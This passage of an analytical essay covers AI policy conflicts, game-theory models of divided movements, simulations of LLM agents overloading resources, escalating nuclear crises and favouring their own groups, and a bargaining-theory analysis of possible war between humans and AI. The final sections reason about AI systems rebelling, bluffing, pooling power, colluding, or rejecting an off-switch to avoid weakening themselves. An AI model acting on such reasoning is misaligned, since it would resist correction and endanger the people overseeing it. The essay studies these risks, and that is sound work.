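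A Democratic landslide makes the results even harder to interpret, because many Republicans would have lost no matter how much the AI groups spent. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Yet Hashim (2026) judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both could be true, since a voter may care about data centres and still vote for their usual party. The clearest result came from local ballot measures on data centres, where voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41.

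### A model of divide and conquer

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) uses game theory to explain why people with a common opponent may fail to unite. A "pro-human movement" wants to restrict AI to uses that help people rather than replace them, and an "AI replacement movement" wants no such limits. The first movement includes current victims, such as illustrators who have lost their income to image generators, and future victims, such as office workers whose jobs are still safe. Future victims can support current victims now or wait and see.

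The pro-human movement has m parts and its opponent has n. The two sides fight a series of battles, one part against one part. The pro-human movement wins the conflict once its victories outnumber its defeats by n, and loses once its defeats outnumber its victories by m. If the opponent has s times as much strength in total, and each side divides its strength equally among its parts, the pro-human movement wins each battle with probability

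p = 1/(1 + sm/n).

Splitting up therefore has two effects. Each part is weaker in battle, but the movement can survive more defeats. Its chance of winning the whole conflict is

q = (1 − (sm/n)^m)/(1 − (sm/n)^(m+n)),

or m/(m + n) when sm = n.

Suppose the opponent is united (n = 1) and twice as strong (s = 2). If the illustrators and office workers unite, a single battle decides the outcome, and they have a 1/3 chance of winning it. If they stay apart, the illustrators fight first, with a 1/5 chance of winning. If the illustrators lose, the office workers have a 1/5 chance of getting the movement back to where it started. The overall chance of winning is 5/21, or about 24 percent. Uniting raises their chance of winning by 2/21, or 9.5 percentage points.

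Each member also loses an amount c at the start by uniting. Victory is worth b to a member in every later year. If the member discounts the future at a rate r, the total value of victory today is B = b/(e^r − 1). A future victim gains by joining if B times the increase in the chance of winning is greater than c. In the example, B must be more than 10.5 times c. If b equals c, an office worker with a discount rate of 5 percent joins, because B is 19.5 times c, but one with a discount rate of 10 percent waits, because B is only 9.5 times c.

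The decision also depends on how strong people believe the opponent is:

| Believed strength of a united opponent | Chance of winning together | Chance of winning apart | Value of victory needed to justify joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 67% | 67% | No value is enough |
| Twice as strong | 33% | 24% | 10.5 times the cost |
| 20 times as strong | 4.8% | 2.5% | 44 times the cost |

People who think either victory or defeat is nearly certain see little reason to make sacrifices for unity. Park and Tegmark call these two mistakes complacency and defeatism. Belief in success can therefore be partly self-fulfilling. If the opponent is twice as strong but office workers believe it is 20 times as strong, many will stay away and the chance of winning will fall from 33 to 24 percent.

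But unity is not always best. Park and Tegmark prove that it is best against a strong enough opponent, and they assume that the opponent is that strong. Against an opponent of equal strength that has split into ten parts, a united movement wins 90 percent of the time, while a movement split into four parts wins 97 percent of the time. This matters because the AI industry is itself split, as the funding of the two campaign networks shows.

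The model also gives every member a veto over uniting, so nobody can benefit from an alliance while leaving the work to others. In a real movement, one office worker's support would hardly change the outcome, so many would leave the effort to someone else. More fundamentally, the model assumes that the same victory would help both kinds of victims. A copyright ruling that restored illustrators' income might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Many supporters of faster progress would also deny that they aim to replace people.

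The historical support is thin. Park and Tegmark describe Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter campaign created by the packaging industry. It encouraged people to blame individuals for waste, which separated environmentalists who wanted to pick up litter from those who wanted less packaging. A plastics industry group later promoted recycling in a similar way. These cases illustrate the mechanism, but Park and Tegmark chose them because they fit, and did not count divided movements that won or united ones that lost. They also quote AI leaders whose remarks could encourage defeatism or complacency, but acknowledge that the quotations do not prove the leaders intended to divide opponents. They call all this "preliminary corroboration".

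The 2025 alliance against the federal measure fits one part of the model well. Bannon and Warren could unite easily because they only had to agree that the measure should be voted down. Writing a law together would have required each side to give up more.

### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

Mills (2026) reported on November 25 in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She linked this view to the company's head, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for people to keep control of the future.

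Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, 2026).

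Much of the quarrel arose because the leaders and the press misdescribed one another's positions. Amodei and Altman both say that people should govern, and both sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. Castro suggests that the divide may be narrower in practice than in rhetoric. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who often blogs about AI safety, calls the original framing uncharitable and finds Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements. The companies also had business reasons to sound different. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handing decisions over to AI would feed a public backlash.

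There is also a real disagreement over handing control to AI, but it divides people within the companies and within the safety camp rather than one group from the other. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a large AI lab who did not want AI to rule humanity permanently but saw no other outcome once superintelligence existed. She also cites the essayist Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from what Amodei and other Anthropic leaders have written that they support a handover.

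Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will take over the direction of society a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience that people in the industry expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If he is right, many people who could resist a handover have the defeatism in Park and Tegmark's model. But the evidence for how common this attitude is comes mainly from conversations and personal impressions.

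Many cases also fall between governing and completing a task, the two categories Amodei distinguishes. An AI that calculates a patient's dose is completing a task, while one that decides which patients receive a scarce treatment is closer to governing. His remark about life-critical decisions could cover both.

On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the leading labs to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Amodei had already said it might be necessary to slow or stop some uses of AI to build more powerful AI, so the two rivals both accept that AI may need limits. But agreeing that people should stay in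 control does little to settle whether to build superintelligence at all. Mowshowitz argues that no company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of a superintelligent system, and that the only better alternative he knows is not to build one.

### Does conflict between the camps do harm?

Loyalty to a camp can distort how people judge evidence. The guide compares AI commentators to sports fans, who cheer or boo each new model depending on which side it seems to help. The minimal-group experiments found mild favouritism even when the groups were only labels, and these camps also have money and careers at stake. Loyalty can also hide what people are arguing about. In Washington, some people justify strict controls on chip exports as a way to beat China, and others justify selling chips freely for the same reason.

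Castro reports that recent polls found broad support for more oversight of AI, but Congress had not passed strong legislation by the election. Camp loyalty is only one possible explanation. Others are that Leading the Future's donors have a financial interest in light regulation, that the president opposes many of the proposed rules, and that people who favour "oversight" in a poll may disagree about any particular law.

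Others see open conflict as part of how democracies work. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball says that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to what the public wants. Rival camps help the public notice problems because each has a reason to look for mistakes that the others would rather ignore. Researchers concerned with present harms exposed bias in products already on sale, and supporters of faster progress look for rules that protect large companies from competition. Although the November quarrel involved exaggeration, it made Amodei say publicly which decisions he would not give to AI.

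Critics sometimes change their minds. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the organisation now called Coefficient Giving, published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. He later came to take the danger from AI seriously, and the organisation has since given more than $530 million for work on it.

This defence of conflict is strongest for harms that people can see and reverse. Voters who disliked data centres could reject them, and can approve them later if they change their minds. Waiting for public anger is a poor way to prevent a loss of control, which might give no clear warning or happen too quickly for anyone to correct, and which the public may not survive. Ball himself expects governments to make many of the rules for advanced AI "in a state of crisis".

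Camps that disagree about the future of AI can still accept the same rule. The RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. People who fear a loss of control can support it for the warnings, and people who worry about corporate power can support it for the disclosure. It also avoids burdening the small companies that supporters of faster progress want to protect. Leading the Future still opposed Bores, but it wants a single national set of rules, so the dispute is partly about which government should regulate AI. The camps can bargain over that more easily than over whether superintelligence will be dangerous.

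## AI agents as rivals in simulations

If states and companies hand more decisions to AI agents to keep up with one another, the danger from their rivalry will also depend on how those agents behave when they compete. Several researchers have tested this behavior in simulations. Most of their agents run on language models, which are programs trained to predict text. These agents receive the rules and updates on the game in writing. The simulated harm ranges from an overloaded power supply to a nuclear war.

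### The El Farol game

El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, gave its name to a problem in game theory, as *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) explains. People want to go to the bar but find it dull when it is crowded, and they all have to decide at the same time. A forecast that everyone shares proves wrong because they all act on it. If everyone expects a quiet evening, for example, they all go and the bar fills up.

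In the general version, N agents each decide whether to use a resource with capacity C, such as electricity or computing power. If more than C of them try, they overload it. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) compares language models in this game with agents that do not reason. Each of these simpler agents tries to use the resource with probability C/N, so that average demand equals capacity.

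With three agents and a capacity of one, each agent goes with probability 1/3. The chance that nobody goes is (2/3)³, or 8/27. The chance that exactly one goes is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)², or 12/27. In the other 7/27 of rounds (25.9 percent), at least two agents go and overload the resource. If each agent flipped a fair coin instead, the overload rate would be 50 percent.

### Larger models, more overload

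Mori and Johnson ran the game 43 times, with three or four agents and between 30 and 100 rounds, for a total of 154 agents if those in each run are counted separately. Each agent saw how many had gone in recent rounds, then chose to go or stay away. It gained a point if it went when there was room or stayed away when there was an overload, and otherwise lost a point. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them that the other players were language models.

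The main comparison used four agents and a resource with a capacity of two. Agents that decided by coin toss would overload the resource in 31.25 percent of rounds. Smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded it in 53.8 percent, and larger ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5 percent.

Mori and Johnson's explanation is that capable models find the same patterns in the same short history and so act alike. If each agent goes with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of total demand is

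Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With four agents, a correlation of 0.5 between their demands makes the variance of total demand 2.5 times as large as it would be if they were independent, so total demand exceeds capacity more often.

Their data give this explanation little support. They report how closely the agents' choices moved together only for some runs with three larger models, and in those runs the choices were no more alike than independent fair coin tosses. Those models mostly just went too often. If three agents each independently go 80 percent of the time, they will exceed a capacity of one agent in about 90 percent of rounds.

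The scoring also encourages agents to go too often. With four agents and a capacity of two, going pays if at most one other agent goes, while staying pays only if all three others go. An agent that stays home while two others use the resource loses a point, even though a third user would have caused an overload. If all four agents go with the same probability p, neither choice is better than the other when

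(1 − p)²(1 + 2p) = p³,

which gives p ≈ 0.65. At this Nash equilibrium they overload the resource in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models, at 53.8 percent, therefore did about as well as self-interested players could be expected to do. Each agent that goes imposes an externality on the rest, and this is enough to produce frequent overload without hostility or shared reasoning.

Only the larger models' result needs another explanation, and it may not be their size. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in other ways, including the instructions that gave some agents a personality. Those instructions had a large effect. These are the results for three larger models with a capacity of one, when all three had the same personality:

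| Personality in the instructions | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious, prefers to avoid crowds | 25% |
| Contrarian, does the opposite of most people | 70% |
| Believes that patterns repeat | 81% |
| Optimistic, expects the bar not to be too crowded | 89% |

A sentence or two of instructions changed the overload rate by up to 64 percentage points, while the rate differed by 19 points between smaller and larger models.

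### Three tribes that never met

Mori and Johnson claim in the paper's subtitle that "tribalism emerges" among the agents. Their tribes are groups of agents with similar behaviour, not factions whose members favour one another. They measured how each agent had behaved, for example how often it went and how long it had to do without the resource, and used an algorithm to sort the 154 agents into three clusters. Most agents in a cluster had never played in the same game, and those that had could not communicate or do one another favours.

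The cluster names are a little confusing, because the "opportunistic" agents, 48.1 percent of the total, were the most insistent and went in 85 percent of rounds. The "aggressive" agents, 27.3 percent, went in 59 percent of rounds and got the resource most efficiently. The "conservative" agents, 24.7 percent, went in only 20 percent of rounds, and three of them never got the resource in 100 rounds.

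The clusters partly reflect the personalities the agents were instructed to have. Most agents with an optimistic personality (73 percent) ended up in the opportunistic cluster, and most cautious agents (58 percent) in the conservative one. Agents without a personality were most often classed as aggressive, so the instructions do not fully explain the clusters.

The clusters are also hard to reconcile with the 72.5 percent overload rate reported for larger models. Four agents overload a capacity of two when at least three of them go, so at that rate the average agent would take part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. But Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their experiments with four larger models in the aggressive cluster, whose members took part in overloads in an average of 21 percent of rounds. Until someone repeats the comparison with matched runs, it is weak evidence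 that more capable agents share resources worse.

### Groups written into the program

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) gave AI agents groups to belong to. He used seven agents running six small models (two agents used the same one), all far weaker than those in current chatbots. He chose small models because chargers, cars and medical devices might run them without an internet connection.

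In each round, an agent's model sees a series of numbers, such as "3,1,2,4,", showing how many agents tried to use the resource recently, and predicts the next number. A separate program, which knows the capacity, adds up the probabilities of all the numbers that would fit. Call this total q. The agent also has a disposition d between 0 and 1, and it tries to use the resource with probability

dq + (1 − d)(1 − q).

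If q is 0.8, the probability of going is 0.8 for a pure follower of the forecast (d = 1), 0.2 for a pure opponent (d = 0), and 0.5 for an agent halfway between them.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. The agents toss coins weighted to C/N.
2. Identical models adjust their dispositions by experience.
3. Different models follow their forecasts without learning.
4. Different models adjust their dispositions by experience.
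5. Different models learn and also form groups.

When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, the coin-tossers caused the least overload and the identical learners the most. When capacity was larger, levels 4 and 5 did best and brought overload close to zero. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps. However, the coin-tossers had an advantage because he set their coins using the capacity and the number of agents, and the agents at the other levels knew neither. The experiment therefore shows that the right rule works better than guessing under scarcity, which is a weaker claim than saying intelligence makes agents worse.

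The comparison between levels 4 and 5 is fairer because only the grouping differs. Grouping lowered overload when the resource was scarce and raised it when the resource was plentiful. In a version with 15 agents, grouping cut the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 6 and raised it by 8.9 points at a capacity of 10.

Johnson explains the benefit with some simple arithmetic. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. If the members of a group always act together, the variance of the group's demand is proportional to the square of its size. For the usual split the squares add up to

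3² + 3² + 1² = 19,

while for a single herd of seven the figure is 7² = 49. Groups therefore keep demand from swinging as far as it would if everyone moved together. When the resource is plentiful, a herd is less of a danger, and the groups make demand swing more than it would among ungrouped agents.

This arithmetic does not fully explain why overload became rarer. If the capacity is two and each bloc goes for the resource with probability 2/7, independently of the others, a herd of seven overloads it in 29 percent of rounds. Two groups of three and a loner overload it in 49 percent, because either group alone exceeds the capacity. The smaller blocs therefore cause milder but more frequent overloads. The herd is also the wrong comparison for level 4, where the agents differ and need not all move together.

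At a capacity of one, the grouped agents overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds. Those that followed the forecast still won 84.2 percent of the time, but mostly by holding back during an overload, which counts as a win even though it brings the agent no electricity or bandwidth.

Johnson's agents formed groups because he wrote a rule that made them do so. Under the rule, agents build up loyalty to a group, leave when their loyalty falls too low, and join the group whose members have the most similar dispositions. He says it remains an open question whether agents would form such groups without it. His study is evidence about how factions affect a shared resource once they exist, and in this study their effect was sometimes good.

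### Nuclear crises between language models

Agents in the El Farol game have no particular enemy, but in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), each agent faced a specific rival. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

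In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear attack, without seeing its opponent's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes on military targets. In 76 percent of the games, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic attack, the kind that destroys cities. Models launched an all-out nuclear attack three times, but only once by choice. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents turned it into a full attack. The rule gave each action at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more extreme than the model intended.

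After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The models differed in this from the leaders they were supposed to resemble, since Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions in 1962.

GPT-5.2's behavior varied the most from game to game. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won 75 percent of its matches, several of them by escalating sharply near the end, after its opponents had learned to expect restraint. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was.

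### How much the rules decided

The scoring makes the models' aggression less surprising. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded as much. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out attack in the same turn, so a side that attacked alone could win. A real leader who launched such an attack would expect the other side to retaliate with its surviving weapons, and millions of people to die on both sides.

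Some of the instructions also favoured attack. In one scenario, each side was told that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. In another, each side was warned that defeat would mean prison or execution for its leaders. Both scenarios also had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the story.

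In response to the charge that he steered the models, Payne points out how differently they behaved under the same instructions. For example, when GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute without a deadline, neither side went beyond hints about nuclear weapons in 40 turns. These differences show that the instructions alone didn't determine the models' behavior, but they don't show how the models would have played if the rules had rewarded compromise.

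A much larger study had milder results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8 and 23 percent of answers, and almost all of these were threats. Even the model that most often recommended using the weapons did so only 1.9 percent of the time.

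Payne's games gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons, so the two results are not directly comparable. An average game had about 31 decisions. If each carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use the weapons in 45 percent of games. That is still less than half the rate Payne observed. The remaining difference could come from his scoring, one escalation provoking another, or the choice of models.

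Jensen and colleagues also found the answers unstable, with all five answers to the same question agreeing only 43 percent of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The language a model reasons in may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, a finding Jensen and colleagues cite. The paper also notes that Payne ran all his simulations in English.

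The more realistic danger is that a language model will give officials bad advice about nuclear war, rather than make the decision itself. No government is known to have let a model make such a decision, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of it. An official who consults a model once may not realise that asking the same question again could produce a different recommendation.

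### Agents with group labels

In Payne's simulations, the models were in conflict from the first turn. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, examined whether a group label is enough to make agents take sides, as it was for Henri Tajfel's schoolboys. She placed agents in small societies, usually of eight, and divided them into groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent split ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. Chen then gave the agents a series of separate choices to find out what influenced them. She tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 societies.

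The label alone had a large effect when agents could not keep points for themselves. On most of the models, agents that had to give away all ten points typically gave their own group's member about 6 more than the outsider, as in a split of 8 to 2. When they could keep points, the difference fell to about 2. Tajfel's schoolboys could not keep anything, so his experiment does not show how much they would have favoured their own group if it had meant giving up points themselves.

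Agents' experience in earlier rounds affected their choices more than their group label did. After ten rounds in which each group had favoured its own members, most models did the same even when it left them worse off, and they also favoured strangers with the same label. To find out why, Chen replaced the real rounds with invented ones. The table shows how many more points agents then gave to the member of their own group than to the outsider. A negative number means they favoured the outsider.

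| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had shared equally | Agent's own group had favoured outsiders | Groups had favoured themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 | −8.1 | −5.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

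Most of the agents copied whatever their group had done, even when it had favoured the other side. Chen therefore attributes the favouritism to conformity rather than loyalty. Opus 5.5 conformed only partly, copying generosity to outsiders but hardly any favouritism. The stronger models also judged an individual by that individual's record when it conflicted with the group's.

The results for GPT-6 Astra show how misleading a single test could be. When its agents played only with one another, they split the points evenly in 590 of 592 answers. They all began by sharing equally, so they had no bias to copy. The same model became strongly biased when it was given a history of favouritism. An agent that seems fair among its own copies might therefore take sides after joining a population that is already divided.

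Attacks by another group did not reliably unite AI agents, whereas at the Robbers Cave camp, cooperation within each group was strongest during the conflict. In Chen's experiments, five rounds of exclusion and theft by the other group made some models favour their own side more and others less. Betrayal by an agent's own group had a much clearer effect. When two members turned on the agent and the rest went along, most agents stopped giving to the group and kept nearly everything. A public reprimand of the offenders by the other members repaired the damage better than an apology or the return of the points.

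These groups were rivals only in a limited sense, since they did not compete for a prize and their points had no value. With the smaller models, rewording the task could remove the effect of experience entirely.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 agents into two groups and had them choose from tables much like Tajfel's, in which a gain for one side was a loss for the other. The agents favoured their own group. When the researchers described the other group as entirely human, the favouritism disappeared, though it could return if the agents were unsure whether the others were really human. The result is mildly reassuring about how these agents treat people. But the agents again gave up nothing whichever way they chose, and Chen found that labels matter most under that condition.

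### From simulations to deployed agents

Companies usually test an AI agent by itself before releasing it. The simulations give a good reason to test agents in groups as well. As *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues, agents that each do their own job competently can still produce a bad result together, which nobody can reliably predict by studying them one at a time.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a similar result from a traffic experiment with more agents than the El Farol studies used. Fifty GPT agents chose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In groups that included people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With fifteen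 agents and five people, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people. The agents all reacted to the same warning in much the same way, without any intent to harm one another.

The percentages from such studies do not apply to deployed agents. They depend on the instructions, the scoring and the model, and models change quickly. The larger models that Mori and Johnson tested are already well behind the best available in late 2026. Deployed agents also have memories, tools and tasks that the simulated ones lacked. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, argue that behaviour arises from all of these together, not from the model alone. Many deployed agents can also message one another, which might help them take turns with a scarce resource or collude against the people they work for.

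Language models are also trained on text about many of the classic experiments, so an agent that favours its group may only be repeating what it has learned about people. Chen's reversed histories are some evidence against this, since the agents favoured the outsiders, which a model repeating Tajfel's result would not do. But she also cites a review that found that 90 percent of studies of language-model societies broke at least one basic rule of sound design.

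None of these studies measures how much danger rivalry adds. Payne's games show that language models can escalate to nuclear war in a contest that rewards escalation. To find out whether competition made the models more reckless, he would have needed to run the same crises under rules that let both sides gain, and compare how often the models used nuclear weapons.

Simulations of AI agents have one advantage over experiments with people. Sherif could not run his summer camp experiment on the leaders of two governments, but a power company can run the exact agents it plans to use, with the same instructions and tools, against one another thousands of times. It can also test remedies. Mori and Johnson suggest letting a language model set the rate at which devices may draw power, while a random number decides which devices draw it in each round. Engineers could then check the simulated results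 in a small real-world trial before relying on them. No such trial is possible for a nuclear crisis, so the evidence would have to come from the simulation alone.

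## Whether humans and AI systems would go to war

In Payne's simulated crises, language models threatened one another on behalf of imaginary states. AI systems might also fight for themselves, if their goals conflicted with people's and they became strong enough to pursue those goals by force. The result could be a destructive war, humanity losing control of its future, or both. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why states fight, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, has applied it to humans and AI.

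### Why fighting is a puzzle

Even the winner of a war loses something, so Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why the two sides do not settle beforehand. He imagines two people who can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. A fight costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each person (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

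Suppose humans and AI systems want the same resources, such as the world's computing power and electricity, with a total value of 1. Suppose also that humans would win a war with probability 0.7, that the winner would take everything, and that the war would do damage worth 0.1 to each side. Fighting is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to humans and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the AI systems, so both sides would do better with any division that gives humans between 0.6 and 0.8. In general, if humans win with probability p, and war does damage h to humans and a to the AI systems, both sides prefer a division that gives humans between p − h and p + a.

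Therefore, neither conflicting goals nor a difference in strength is enough to cause a war. The stronger side can demand a larger share, and the weaker side is better off granting it than fighting.

The theory assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the two sides can divide whatever they disagree about. People can usually compromise even when a dispute looks indivisible, by adding payments, taking turns or drawing lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. If the dispute is over whether to switch an AI system off, the system might accept running on fewer computers. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible disputes are really commitment problems, because the two sides could always draw lots if they trusted each other to accept the result.

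### When the sides misjudge each other

Suppose humans still put their own chance of winning at 0.7, but the AI systems put theirs at 0.6 instead of 0.3. Humans now insist on a share of at least 0.6 and the AI systems on at least 0.5, which together exceed the whole. No deal is possible when the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of war. In this example, the estimates add up to 1.3 and the threshold is 1.2.

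The sides could correct such a mistake by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to mislead the other. A side that looks stronger gets a better deal, so neither believes the other's boasts. Revealing a real advantage can also destroy it. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan could not have corrected the Russians' overconfidence without showing them how it planned to fight.

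A side may also knowingly risk war. Suppose humans make one final demand, and know only that war would cost the AI systems something between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. If humans demand 0.7, the AI systems accept whatever their cost is. If humans demand 0.75, there is a 25 percent chance that the AI systems' cost is below 0.05, in which case they fight. The larger demand still gives humans slightly more on average, 0.7125 rather than 0.7, so their best choice is to risk a war that both sides could have avoided.

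Uncertainty of this kind makes war possible but not inevitable. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon's theory can therefore help identify dangerous conditions, but it gives no probability of war between humans and AI.

### When one side is losing ground

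A commitment problem can cause war even if both sides know everything. For AI, the most important source of such problems is a shift in power.

Suppose there are two periods, and the resources are worth 1 in each. Humans would win a war now with probability 0.7, but with probability only 0.05 in the second period, because the AI systems will have improved. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period, and whoever wins now keeps all the resources in both periods. Attacking now is therefore worth 2 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.2 to humans.

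To prevent the attack, the AI systems could let humans have everything in the first period, which is worth 1. But in the second period they would rather fight than leave humans more than 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.15 to humans, so they attack. (Fearon counts the cost of a war only once, which raises the value of attacking to 1.3 and leads to the same result.)

| Outcome | Humans | AI systems | Total |
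|---|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| The best peace for humans that the AI systems would keep | 1.15 | 0.85 | 2 |
| A binding deal that gives humans 0.7 in each period | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2 |

Both sides would gain from the binding deal in the last row, but nobody can enforce it once the AI systems are stronger. Fearon points out that the declining side in such a case attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked.

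A longer future makes the problem worse. Over ten periods, if the humans' chance of winning is 0.05 from the second period onward, attacking now is worth 6 to them, while the best peace is worth only 2.35. The rising side can help by limiting its own growth. In the two-period example, humans would accept peace if their later chance of winning stayed at 0.1 or above and the AI systems were as generous as possible.

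A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. If humans would win with probability 0.85 by attacking first and 0.55 if the AI systems attacked first, humans will attack unless they get a share of at least 0.75. The AI systems will attack if humans get more than 0.65, so no division keeps both from attacking. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large between states, since those that went to war in 1914 had earlier been at peace with the same weapons. A surprise cyberattack or a sudden shutdown might give a larger advantage.

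### Applying the theory to AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with people's, and the ability to plan around what others will do. Even without a government, many copies of one system could act together, or different systems could pool money and protect one another. Goldstein also considers a civil war in which badly treated AI systems rebel inside an existing country.

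He expects both sides to have trouble predicting who would win. Tests measure how many questions a model answers correctly, which is little help in predicting its chances in a war. Nobody has fought such a war, and developers do not fully understand how their systems reach decisions. Biological weapons would be useless against software, and the AI systems might make decisions far faster than people could follow.

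However, an uncertain outcome does not by itself cause war, because two sides that agree the odds are even have as much room for a deal as two sides that agree on any other odds. Goldstein recognises this and gives three reasons why humans and AI systems might disagree about the odds: they may analyse evidence differently, either side may bluff, and many people may be overconfident because they cannot imagine AI as anything but an obedient tool.

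Of the three reasons, only bluffing fits Fearon's strict version of the theory, in which two rational sides with the same information reach the same estimate. The other two require at least one side to reason badly, whereas Goldstein presents his analysis as a worst case in which war may occur even if both sides play their best strategies. These two reasons could still be more realistic, since Fearon suspects that limited reasoning causes more disagreements about relative strength than military secrets do.

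Goldstein's argument about shifts in power is stronger. More data and computing power make AI systems predictably more capable, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because gradual change leaves both sides time to adjust their bargain. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent such a jump in Iraq's power.

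Some compromises would shift power between the two sides. An AI system would be weaker in every later dispute if it agreed to have an off-switch, and people would be weaker if they let it improve itself. Even a side that wants peace may therefore refuse such a compromise.

### Keeping a war limited

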